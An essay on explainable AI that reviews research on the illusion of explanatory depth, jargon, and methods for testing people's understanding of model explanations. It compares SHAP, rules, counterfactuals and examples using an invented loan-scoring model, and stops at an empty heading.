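Most people are confident they know how a zip works until somebody asks them to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Their ratings fell after they had tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures like cooking pasta.

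One likely reason is that people mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that English encourages this confusion. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. Similarly, a customer who knows that a credit model "predicts whether you'll repay" could easily feel that she understands the model when she knows only what it is for.

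In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found that after trying to explain one thing, such as a zip, participants also reported knowing less about things they hadn't explained, such as how snow forms. Two of the three experiments included a comparison group that explained nothing, so the drop wasn't just an effect of rating everything twice. The experiment is usually taken to show that trying to explain a zip reveals the gaps in one's knowledge of zips, but the fall in someone's rating is partly a general loss of confidence, so it doesn't exactly measure how little they knew about the particular thing.

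Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, applied the method to medical decisions. They asked people to rate their understanding of how a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer, then to try to explain the process and rate their understanding again. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, ran similar experiments about judges, recruiters and radiologists. They compared people who had just tried to explain the process with people who had not yet tried. The table gives average ratings out of 7. The skin-cancer figures come from a poster of the study, Cadario (2020).

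| Decision | Human, before explaining | Human, after | Algorithm, before explaining | Algorithm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding skin cancer | 5.08 | 4.52 | 3.99 | 3.83 |
| Judging the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Assessing job interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Reading MRI scans | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

In every row, trying to explain the algorithm lowered the rating less than trying to explain the human did. Cadario and colleagues interpret this as a larger illusion about doctors, rather than a more stubborn one about AI, and the figures support them. People began with much lower ratings for the algorithm, so they had less false confidence to lose. After explaining, they rated the human and the algorithm more similarly.

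Bonezzi and colleagues traced part of the difference to projection. People assume that a judge thinks roughly as they would, so they mistake their own reasoning for knowledge of the judge's. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people are good at predicting who will reoffend, and told others that ordinary people are bad at it. The first group had a much larger illusion of understanding the judge. Their ratings fell by 1.38 points after explaining, compared with 0.48 in the second group. The message made no clear difference to the illusion about the algorithm. In another experiment, participants who first described how they differed from a radiologist lost most of their illusion about the radiologist.

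The feeling of understanding can return quickly, which is a reason for anyone writing explanations to be wary of it. Cadario and colleagues also showed people a diagram of how a doctor or an algorithm decides. In one version, the algorithm compared a photo of a mole with a library of harmless and cancerous ones. In one of these experiments, people who saw the diagram rated their understanding of the algorithm at 5.71, against 4.20 for those who didn't, and seeing it made people more willing to use the algorithm. The researchers then ran two Google ads for a real skin-cancer app. An ad stating only that the algorithm checks for cancerous moles got clicks 3.29% of the time. An ad stating that it checks how similar moles are to cancerous ones in shape, size and colour had nearly double that rate, 6.36%. That one sentence about the method can't have taught people much about how the app reaches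 a verdict, or how often the verdict is wrong.

### When jargon helps and when it hurts

Technical terms can produce a similar feeling with even less content. Some earlier studies found that jargon made explanations more satisfying, while others found that it made them harder to understand. In nine experiments with 6,698 people, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025, *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*) worked out why the findings differed.

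The first three experiments varied how much an explanation explained. Participants read, for example, why burning scented candles might cause bladder cancer. The circular version only restated the link, attributing it to unspecified changes in how bladder cells replicate. A minimal version gave part of the mechanism, and a complete one described the steps by which chemicals from the candle damage genetic material. Each version had three wordings, one in plain language, one with technical terms such as "base excision repair" added, and one with technical terms replacing some of the plain words. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7.

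| Explanation | Satisfaction with plain version | Effect of adding jargon on satisfaction | Effect of replacing plain words with jargon on satisfaction | Effect of adding jargon on comprehensibility | Effect of replacing plain words with jargon on comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 | no clear change | −0.48 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | no clear change | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
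| Complete | 4.40 | no clear change | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

People found circular explanations more satisfying but less comprehensible when jargon replaced plain words. Jargon did not help minimal or complete explanations. The complete explanation in plain words also scored well above the circular one with jargon, so a writer who has a real explanation gains nothing by adding jargon.

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical term fills it. They tested this by asking participants how many gaps an explanation had. Participants saw fewer gaps in circular explanations when jargon was added, and this accounted statistically for much of the rise in satisfaction. Invented words such as "dryholysis" also had this effect, so readers can't have been learning anything from the terms. Jargon also made the writer look more like an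 expert, but that doesn't seem to explain the rise in satisfaction, because it did the same for complete explanations without making them more satisfying.

That statistical link is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people rated the gaps and their satisfaction one after the other, and how much they liked an explanation overall could have affected both ratings. The later experiments are more persuasive because they exposed the gaps directly, by having participants try to answer a follow-up question about the explanation or write their own. Afterwards, participants were less satisfied with the circular explanations that contained jargon, but writing their own explanation slightly increased their satisfaction with the plain circular ones.

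Readers of AI explanations may be especially exposed to this, because circular explanations of AI decisions are easy to write. "We declined your application because our model assessed it as high risk" gives almost no reason beyond the decision itself. If the bank replaced "our model" with "our gradient-boosted ensemble" and Cruz and Lombrozo are right, some readers would assume that the answer lies in the part they don't understand. A developer can check an explanation by removing every technical term and seeing whether any reason is left.

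Cruz and Lombrozo point out that readers who are satisfied by jargon aren't necessarily irrational if they treat an unfamiliar term as a placeholder for knowledge that experts have. In several of their experiments, jargon made people more eager to consult an expert. But the placeholder is useful only if some expert has the missing explanation, and there may be no such expert for a model that nobody can fully interpret.

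### Does this carry over to AI?

Most of this evidence comes from studies that used examples such as aliens, zips, candles and wet lawns. The participants were largely students or paid online volunteers, who had much less at stake than someone who has been refused a loan. That person may read an explanation more carefully or more suspiciously than they did.

Still, there is good reason to expect the main habits to carry over to AI decisions. Inference suppression and discounting depend on what the reader already knows, so an applicant who thinks of her savings when a person turns her down will also think of them when a program does. Miller also cites de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect them to explain themselves as people do. Researchers have since found the illusion of explanatory depth in users of AI systems too.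 The size of the effects does not carry over. Cadario and Bonezzi's results show that people are much more modest about how well they understand algorithms than about how well they understand doctors or judges, so a figure like Lombrozo's factor of four should not be applied to credit models.

A more serious worry is that much of this research measured which explanations people like. Developers who follow it could produce explanations that name one striking cause, include an impressive term and satisfy readers without improving their understanding. Miller's review is open to this criticism because it recommends building on the way people select explanations while acknowledging that this selection is biased.

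These findings are best used as warnings. A writer who knows that readers overrate single causes can judge when to stress a second one. The research on suppression and discounting concerns which conclusions people draw, not which explanations they like, so a writer can use it to foresee wrong conclusions and try to prevent them. Satisfaction still matters, because an applicant who finds a letter unreadable will stop reading it, however accurate it is. But her satisfaction doesn't show that she understood the letter.

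A person can often name the one or two things that decided a matter, but a model may have added up hundreds of small influences, none of which stands out. Selecting a few of them for a short explanation would then misdescribe the decision. Asking a contrastive question helps somewhat, because only the inputs on which this applicant differs from approved ones are relevant, and there may be few of those. If there are still dozens, the honest explanation is that no single factor decided the case, even though readers will find that unsatisfying.

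Finally, a reason that sounds human can be false of a machine. "The system was worried about your job security" suggests that the system had a concept of job security and weighed it, when it may have used only the number of months in her current post. Bonezzi's experiments didn't test whether this does harm, but their results suggest why it could. People project their own reasoning onto whatever seems similar to them, so they may place the same unearned confidence in an algorithm that sounds like a loan officer as they do in a loan officer. They might then assume that the algorithm would make allowances for maternity leave, as most people would. Claude's account of carrying the 1 could mislead readers in the same way, because it described how a person adds.

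Defenders of human-sounding explanations reply that people knowingly attribute beliefs and goals to machines. Clark and Fischer (2023) argue that people treat a social robot much as they treat a ventriloquist's dummy, playing along with the character while knowing that it's a machine. Talk of beliefs and goals can also be a useful shorthand when it predicts behaviour correctly, as when someone says that a chess program wants to protect its queen. Both points are fair, but a refused loan applicant has seen only one decision, so she can't check whether the shorthand predicts what the model will do. It's safer to attribute purposes to the people who had them. An explanation could say that the bank wanted to avoid defaults and chose the pass mark, and that the model gave her a score below it, mostly because she had been in her job for only five months.

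## Testing whether people have understood

A bank could test whether its refusal letter helps people understand its model by giving the letter to volunteers and asking them what the model would decide about other applicants. Such tests are easy to get wrong, and designing a good one requires AI researchers, domain experts and cognitive scientists.

### Who judges what

AI researchers should first check that the explanation describes the model accurately, because there is little point in testing whether people understood one that doesn't. The domain expert judges whether the explanation is relevant and picks the test cases, which the AI researchers then run through the model to produce the answer key. For a loan model, the cases should resemble the applications a lender gets and include enough borderline ones and enough of the mistakes that would cost the borrower or the bank money. The cognitive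 scientist decides what participants see and when, sets up a comparison group, and works out what score to expect from guessing.

A team without AI researchers could show that people had understood an explanation and never learn that the explanation was wrong, as Claude's was when it said it added numbers by carrying the 1.

A team without a cognitive scientist may treat the domain expert's approval as proof that other readers will understand. Suh and colleagues came across a few papers whose teams had developed a model with domain experts but never formally tested whether anyone, including those experts, understood it. They add that domain experts can be "vastly overconfident" in their understanding of methods they helped design.

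The loan experiment in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021) used a model with problems that a lending expert could have caught. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, from LMU Munich's computer science institute, asked people to act as private lenders and work out how the model predicted whether borrowers would default. To keep the task manageable, they trained the model only on the seven inputs that had a few fixed categories, which included gender and number of dependents but excluded numerical inputs such as income. A lender would have objected to both choices, since income is one of the first things lenders look at and US law bars them from using gender. Participants' common sense about lending then hindered them. One noticed that the model rated self-employed people in rural areas as high risk, said "That does not make sense", and missed that gender also had an effect. People did badly on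 the test that followed, which may have been partly because the model was strange, rather than because the explanation was poor.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sort tests into three levels by how much of the real situation they keep.

At the top level, the intended users do their real work with the explanation. Loan officers might decide on applications with and without explanations while researchers count how many of the model's mistakes they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones written by a person, a demanding standard. A good result is direct evidence that the explanation helps in that job, though it may not carry over to other jobs, such as radiology. A bad result is harder to interpret, since the officers may have misunderstood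 the explanation, or understood it but been too busy to use it. These studies are also expensive because they require paying professionals for their time.

At the middle level, lay people do a simplified version of the task, such as predicting what the loan model will decide. Researchers can recruit hundreds of people cheaply and vary one thing at a time, such as the time allowed for reading. These studies can show whether people are able to understand an explanation when they pay attention to it, but not whether a loan officer with forty files to review would read it.

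At the bottom level, a program tests explanations without human participants by measuring a property that is supposed to make them understandable, such as how few factors they mention. This measurement is useful only if earlier experiments have linked that property to human understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim think these tests suit methods that have already done well in tests with people, methods too immature to be worth a human study, and cases where experimenting on people would be unethical.

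Some researchers now have language models take the tests in place of people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), both human users and language models predicted a system's behaviour before and after seeing its explanations. Using a language model is quick and cheap, but according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), the model can bypass the explanation. If it can work out the answer from the case alone, it will score well however bad the explanation is. Results from language models still belong at the bottom level until someone shows that people score the same way.

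### Predicting what the system will do

The usual test at the middle level is forward simulation, in which people predict the system's output for a given case. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, give a recent version. They used two models, one that sorted wines by quality and another that sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous, each from six attributes. In a first study with 24 students, participants did the following for each of ten cases:

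1. They saw the attributes and predicted the model's answer without any explanation.
2. They saw an explanation as well and predicted again. It was either a set of weights for the attributes or a decision tree. The researchers hid the answer that the explanation would give, so participants had to work it out.
3. They saw what the model had answered.

The researchers called the outcomes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that nobody could score well by knowing about mushrooms. A forward simulation test counts a prediction as right if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. Someone who recognises a poisonous mushroom and answers "poisonous" gets the question wrong if the model classifies it as edible.

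Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how well people predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. The difference between the two scores shows roughly how much the explanations helped, but people also improve with practice, so it's safer to include a second group that never sees explanations. That group should get prediction-only support, meaning the same practice cases with the model's answers and nothing else. People can learn a good deal from these examples, so only improvement beyond that group's should be attributed to the explanations.

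In counterfactual simulation, participants say what change to a case would change the model's output. Bin Rawshan and colleagues told participants to "select one attribute and change it as little as possible" so that the model would give the other answer. Researchers score a response by running the altered case through the model and checking whether the output changes. Recording the size of the change is also useful, because a participant who raises an applicant's income from $30,000 to $10 million may well turn a refusal into an approval without having any idea where the boundary is.

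In Bin Rawshan and colleagues' main study, 340 people completed about 27,600 of these forward and counterfactual tasks and did worse on the counterfactual ones. The researchers attribute this to having to reason backwards from the answer to the input. An applicant planning to reapply has to reason this way too, so a good forward score is not enough to show that an explanation would help her.

(Hase and Bansal use "counterfactual simulation" for a slightly different task. They showed people a case, the model's output and an explanation, then altered the case themselves and asked what the model would now say. This is simpler to score, but people no longer have to find the change that matters.)

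### Explaining the system back

Prediction tests can miss false beliefs that happen not to affect the chosen cases. A researcher can look for these by asking people to describe in their own words how the system works (teach-back). *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to score the answers. The scorer breaks an expert's account into its concepts, the relations between them, and the full statements they form, then counts how many of each appear in the participant's version. The paper's example, an account of a car's cruise control, contains ten concepts, seven relations and six statements, one of which is that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft.

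Suppose the reference account for a loan model has six statements. A short credit history lowers the score, missed payments lower it, a higher income raises it, debts matter more when income is low, savings have no effect, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 600. A participant mentions the first three and adds that older applicants lose points, which is false. She has covered 50% of the account, and 75% of what she said is true. Researchers need both figures, because someone who listed every factor they could think of would cover most of the account by accident. They also need to check the reference account against the model, since scoring answers against a lender's theory of who repays would be misleading. Ideally, two people score each answer separately without knowing which explanation the participant saw.

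Assessing people's written accounts of a system takes far longer than marking their predictions, and it penalises people who understand the system but write badly. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method, because different methods can give conflicting results. They cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system didn't predict its behaviour any better, and another in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect idea of how it worked. As a compromise, they suggest studying 10 to 12 participants in depth. If those who give better accounts also perform better, later studies can measure performance alone.

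They also suggest asking for a reason and a confidence rating with every prediction. The reason can expose a lucky guess. The confidence rating helps find people who are confident but wrong, who are the most likely to act on their mistake.

Tests like these require participants to be comfortable with sliders, percentages and long written answers, which excludes some of the people affected by automated decisions. In *Remember Non-Specialists?*, Nneke, Crockett and Latham (2024) proposed adapting psychologists' measures of mental models for non-technical participants, especially people with low digital literacy or without the confidence to question an automated decision. They tried the measures with explanations of a model that classified cancer diagnoses. Some explanations came from SHAP, a feature attribution method that gives each input a number for its share in the decision, and others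 consisted of examples. After one training session on SHAP, participants trusted the SHAP explanations more, but 81% thought the examples were more useful. These results measure participants' opinions, so they don't show which kind of explanation people understood better. A team testing explanations with non-technical participants could let them answer aloud and replace "a 70% risk" with "7 people in 10".

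### What rating scales measure

Asking people whether they were happy with an explanation is much quicker than testing whether they understood it. Hoffman and colleagues wrote the widely known Explanation Satisfaction Scale as part of their work for an explainable AI programme at the US defence research agency DARPA. Users rate eight statements from 1 to 5. The statements cover whether they understand how the system works; whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough and complete; whether it tells them how to use the system and serves their goals; and whether it shows how accurate the system is and when to trust it.

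Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand. They also wrote a "goodness checklist" of seven yes-or-no questions for researchers or domain experts who did not build the system. The questions are nearly the same as those on the satisfaction scale, but these reviewers judge the explanation on its own, whereas users fill in the scale after working with the system.

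The evidence behind the scale is thin. At a DARPA meeting, 35 people, mostly researchers and computer scientists, judged which statements belonged on it. People who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. To test whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones, the team had eight students and junior researchers rate explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. The published scale has eight statements rated up to 5, for a maximum of 40, so the team must have tested a different version. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and false statements. Even if the scale can detect those flaws, it may not distinguish explanations that teach people something from ones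 that only sound as if they do.

Satisfaction ratings are still useful for finding out why readers gave up on a letter or what they thought was missing. Hoffman and colleagues never offered them as a substitute for a test. The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), lists satisfaction and the user's mental model as two of six things to measure.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a bank wants to test an explanation of a model that approves or refuses loans. It randomly assigns 60 people to receive the explanation and 60 to go without it, and each person predicts the model's decisions on 20 applications. The model approves half of them, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. The group without the explanation gets 62% right on average, and the group with it gets 71%. In both groups, individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

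The explanation seems to have added 9 points. The uncertainty in that figure depends on how much individuals vary and how many there are:

standard error = √(12²/60 + 12²/60) ≈ 2.2 points

95% interval = 9 ± 1.96 × 2.2, or about 4.7 to 13.3 points

Chance alone would rarely produce a gain this large, but the true gain could easily be 5 points or 13.

A score of 62% also overstates how much people understood, because guessing alone would get about half the answers right. If a person knows the answer in a share *k* of the cases and guesses in the rest, their expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, which means that *k* = 2 × score − 1. By this formula, people knew the answer 24% of the time without the explanation and 42% of the time with it. The gain rises from 9 points to 18 only because the formula doubles every difference between scores, and the interval also doubles in width, to between about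 9 and 27. The corrected figures are useful mainly for showing the bank that even people who read the explanation knew the answer in fewer than half the cases. They are rough, since people often have a hunch that is better than a random guess.

The bank shouldn't use this test to tell which individuals understood. With only 20 questions, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 10 or 11 points, which is most of the 12 points the bank observed.

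A more serious problem is that the explanation may have given the answers away. If it included a phrase such as "the missed payments led to the refusal" in five of the 20 cases, participants could copy those answers from the text. If they learned nothing else, they would get those five right and 62% of the other 15, which makes 14.3 out of 20, or about 71%. The bank would see the same 9-point gain even though nobody understood the model any better.

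To rule this out, the bank can split the session into a practice phase and a test phase. During practice, both groups study the same applications and the model's decisions, and one group also reads the explanations. During the test, everyone predicts the decisions on new applications without explanations. If the group that read explanations still does better, it must have learned something from them that applies beyond the practice cases. If both groups score 62%, reading the explanations did not improve predictions on new applications.

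Hiding the explanation means the test partly measures memory. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people had more trouble recalling decision-tree rules than reading them, and made less accurate predictions as a result. Being hard to remember is a flaw in an explanation that someone will read only once. But a loan officer who has the explanation on screen all day doesn't need to remember it, so a fairer test for the officer would also show explanations for the new cases, with the decision and any wording that reveals it removed.

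### Feeling that one has understood

Researchers have often collected ratings and test scores from the same people, and the two often do not match. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them with counterfactual simulation.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked whether prediction tests were a good guide to how people would use an AI system. They showed people 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal. The AI was wrong about six of them. Its explanations were either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them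 saw both the AI's answer and an explanation.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI:** correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| **Judging the meal:** correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

People who judged the meals themselves had more trust in the AI that listed ingredients, yet they more often failed to correct its mistakes. The prediction test didn't reveal this difference, and people who took it preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suggest that predicting an AI forces people to study the explanation, while people making their own decisions can skip it. When they had 11 more people judge the meals while thinking aloud,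 eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction test. Having to talk may have made them focus on the explanations, though 11 people are too few to establish much.

Participants in this study's prediction test could have scored higher by ignoring the explanations and assuming that the AI was always right. They could see each meal's true fat content, and the AI was right about 18 of the 24 meals, so this strategy would have scored 75%, compared with the 64% that participants achieved. The study is good evidence that success in predicting an AI doesn't always go with success in using one. It's weaker evidence against prediction tests in general, because a better test would have included a group without explanations and shown how badly both styles of explanation were doing.

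Chromik and colleagues asked 107 online participants to rate their understanding of the loan model five times, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.33 after participants had seen only the model's predictions, and rose to 4.75 after they had explored a table coloured to show SHAP's figures. It changed little when they wrote down how the model worked (4.61) or took a test (4.63), but fell to 3.64 after they saw their marks. On average, they had answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, when guessing would have produced 1.86. Corrected for guessing, their score was about 13%.

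Another 40 participants did the study on a video call with a moderator. They scored only slightly better, at 2.85, but their confidence dropped earlier, from 4.60 to 3.95, when they tried to write their explanation. They also spent about 11 minutes writing it, compared with 7. Explaining a system back seems to correct overconfidence only in people who make a real attempt at it.

Chromik and colleagues tested only people who had seen the explanations, so the scores can't show whether SHAP taught them anything. The final ratings may also be too low. Participants ended up less confident than they had been before seeing any explanation, but learning that they had got five out of eight questions wrong would discourage most people, whatever they had understood.

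A later experiment included the missing group and hid the explanations during the test. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people work out when hypothetical Americans should start drawing their Social Security pension to receive the most money over their lifetimes. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best filing ages after each one. A third of the participants got no explanation. Another third got a real one, for instance that someone with a long lifespan should file later because this increases the monthly payments. The rest got an empty one, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". Everyone then worked through ten new scenarios without help.

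People who read real explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who read empty explanations and 2.87 for those who read none. The difference between real and empty explanations was clear. Between real explanations and none, the difference was statistically significant for the bonus money people earned by being accurate, but not for the error in years. Yet people were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were real or empty.

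That last result is a little less damning than it looks, because two of the three statements in the satisfaction measure were about enjoying the agent or working with it. Another set was about whether the explanations had given people insight, and those who agreed with these statements did tend to make smaller errors. But Shymanski and colleagues collected the ratings after participants had seen how well they did on each test question, so people may have been rating their own performance.

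Research on counterfactual explanations shows the same split between ratings and scores. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) notes that people consistently report understanding a system better after reading these explanations, while tests have given mixed results. Its experiment found no statistically significant improvement from the usual kind of counterfactual explanation, which names a single alternative value. It also found that explanations helped people while they could see the AI's prediction, but little of this understanding transferred.

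Researchers still rely on participants' own ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026), a study with 128 participants, AI-written explanations of XAI charts raised perceived understanding and perceived trust. Those ratings don't measure whether people read the charts correctly.

If a team has to use ratings, it can at least collect them at a good moment. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that make recommendations to groups, asked people how well they understood the system before and after a six-question test, and used only the later answer in its analysis. Chromik's figures suggest also showing people their marks before asking for the rating, since taking the test made almost no difference to how much the online participants thought they knew.

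## Choosing a form of explanation

A team that knows how it will test an explanation still has to choose its form, usually feature attributions, rules, counterfactuals or examples. All four can describe the same refusal accurately but give readers different ideas of it. This is easiest to see with a model small enough to check by hand.

Suppose a bank scores applicants on their yearly income in thousands of dollars, their debts as a share of that income, and their years in their current job:

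score = 0.05 × (income − 40) − 4 × (debt ratio − 0.30) + 0.2 × (years in job − 3)

The bank approves anyone who scores 0 or above. The numbers subtracted inside the brackets are the average applicant's, so the average applicant only just passes. One applicant earns $36,000, has debts of 45% of her income and has been in her job for four years. Her income contributes −0.20, her debts −0.60 and her time in the job +0.20. Her total score is −0.60, so the bank refuses her.

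| Form | What she might read | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Debts −0.60, income −0.20, time in job +0.20 | How far each figure would have to move |
| Rule | We nearly always refuse people who earn $40,000 or less and have debts of 40% or more | What happens to everyone else |
| Counterfactual | We would have approved you with debts of 30%, or with an income of $48,000 | Which factor counted most |
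| Example | We also refused someone with an income of $38,000, debts of 43% and four years in the job | Which of the similarities mattered |

Here anyone can work these out from the formula. With an opaque model, software has to estimate them by feeding the model many cases and recording its outputs.

### Feature attribution: LIME and SHAP

LIME makes up many cases similar to the applicant's, runs them through the model, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, with the closest cases counting most. The weights in that sum serve as the explanation. The invented bank's model is already a weighted sum, so LIME would recover its weights of 0.05, −4 and 0.2. For a more complicated model, the weights only approximate how the model treats cases close to the applicant's, and they can change with how wide a range of cases LIME uses.

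Raw weights are easy to misread because their size depends on the units of the inputs. Debt seems to matter 80 times as much as income (4 against 0.05) only because the bank records debts as a fraction. If it recorded them in percentage points, the weight would be −0.04, slightly smaller in size than income's. Software can avoid this problem by putting the inputs on a common scale.

SHAP answers a different question, which is how the applicant's score came to differ from the average score. It divides the difference among the inputs so that the shares add up exactly:

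her score = average score + share for income + share for debts + share for time in job

For an opaque model, the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Take a sample of other applicants and average their scores.
2. Replace one of their inputs, such as income, with hers, and record how much the average changes.
3. Replace the next input, and continue until every input is hers.
4. Repeat this for every possible order of inputs and average the changes, because the effect of an input may depend on which others already have her values.

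Three inputs have six possible orders, but twenty have more than two quintillion, so the software takes shortcuts or samples some of the orders.

With the invented model, every order gives the same shares, because each input adds its own amount whatever the others are. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows that SHAP values have this property only for additive models. Suppose the bank also subtracted 0.40 when an applicant had both a below-average income and above-average debts. Her score would now be −1.00. If SHAP compared her with a single average applicant, it would split the penalty equally, giving −0.80 for debts and −0.40 for income. Cutting her debts to the average would cancel the whole penalty, and she would get the loan. But a reader of the SHAP values would expect the cut to add only 0.80,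 leaving her at −0.20 and still refused.

This problem also occurs with real models. Günther and colleagues plotted SHAP values for patients with similar records in a model that predicts heart disease. The values for age were higher for older patients, so a doctor would probably conclude that raising a patient's age raises the predicted risk. But when the researchers raised one patient's age and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell.

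SHAP values also depend on the comparison group, which a reader may never learn about. Suppose the bank compared our applicant with a typical approved applicant, who earns $50,000, has debts of 28% and has been in the job for four years. Her income would account for −0.70 and her debts for −0.68. Income would become the main reason for the refusal, although neither she nor the model had changed. If a US lender must state its principal reasons, the choice of comparison group could determine which reason comes first on the notice.

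### Rules

Anchors, a common method for finding rules, looks for a short list of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same answer. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) used it to explain loan decisions. The model had to give the same answer in at least 95% of the cases that met a rule's conditions, a share called the rule's precision. Among the rules that met this threshold, the program chose the one with the greatest coverage, meaning that its conditions applied to the largest share of all cases.

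The bank's rule about incomes of $40,000 or less and debts of 40% or more has exceptions. An applicant exactly at both limits who has been in the same job for six years scores +0.20 and gets the loan. A reader who sees only the rule can't tell that time in the job sometimes outweighs the other factors.

A more tempting mistake is to assume that anyone who avoids the rule's conditions will be approved. Our applicant might conclude that she will get the loan once her debts fall below 40%, but at 39% she would score −0.36 and the bank would refuse her again. The rule gives conditions that guarantee a refusal, but the bank can also refuse applicants who don't meet them.

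### Counterfactuals

Programs that generate counterfactuals search for a case close to the applicant's that would get the opposite decision. One program, DiCE, returns several distinct counterfactuals to give people a choice. Our applicant could have passed with debts of 30%, an income of $48,000 or seven years in the job, or with a combination such as debts of 37.5% and an income of $42,000.

Which of these is "closest" depends on how the program weighs a dollar of income against a dollar of debt. She may find it much easier to pay off $5,400 of debt than to earn another $12,000 a year, but somebody else may not. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes a study that gave 41 people 34 credit refusals each, and found that individuals had their own limits on how much change they would accept in a particular input. (The study personalised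 the refusals using what each person had preferred in an earlier session.)

A counterfactual doesn't show which reasons mattered most. If the bank told our applicant only that an income of $48,000 would have been enough, she could easily think that her income was the main problem, even though her debts counted three times as much.

She might also take the advice as a promise. Günther and colleagues describe an applicant who must raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000 and plans to save $5,000 a year. She assumes that a higher balance would also be fine and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. She may also assume that it applies to other people like her. With a complicated model, all three assumptions can be false, and she could not tell this from the counterfactual.

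Even in the invented model, the $48,000 figure can be wrong, because her inputs affect one another. If she gets a raise and her debts stay at $16,200, they become a smaller share of her income, so she would pass at about $42,500. But if she reaches $48,000 by changing employers, her years in the job go back to zero, her score is −0.35, and the bank refuses her again even though she followed the suggestion in the letter.

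Günther and colleagues propose an "explanation card" that lists the conditions under which its advice stops being valid. In their example, for a model trained on German credit data, the advice is to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks, which will work only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. The card also warns that a change of job or in the number of dependants could change the decision. This makes the bank, which can inspect the model, responsible for identifying the limits, although the applicant still has to read and remember several conditions.

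A related form describes a change that would *not* have helped. For example, the bank could write, "Even if you had earned $44,000, we would still have refused you, because your debts were 45% of your income." *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) asked people to choose between "even if" statements with and without the "because" part, and they preferred the fuller version. This is evidence only about what people like, but the fuller version also identifies the obstacle, which an ordinary counterfactual about income would have left out.

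### Examples

The simplest way to find an example is to put the inputs on a common scale and measure the distance between the applicant and every past case. Cau and Spano chose the three closest applications from the training data and showed what the model predicted for each, highlighting the inputs that differed.

*Comparables XAI* (2026) argues that examples suit lay users because the alternatives often require them to read graphs, numbers or logical rules. But readers must infer most of the reasons for a decision from an example themselves. Our applicant can see that someone with similar income and debts was also refused, but not which similarity mattered. Even a comparison with an approved applicant who differed only in having spent eight years in their job would show that time in the job can matter, but not how many years are enough.

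The software may also measure similarity differently from the model. Two applicants can have similar values on every input but fall on opposite sides of the pass mark. One solution is a model that decides by comparing each new case with a set of typical cases, called prototypes. The model then uses the example to reach its decision, though it may compare cases in terms that people find hard to follow.

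The meaning of "outcome" also matters. If the bank reports only that its model refused a similar applicant, this shows the model is consistent, but our applicant may mistake it for evidence that people like her default. The bank doesn't know whether the person it refused would have repaid.

### Do any of the forms help people predict the model?

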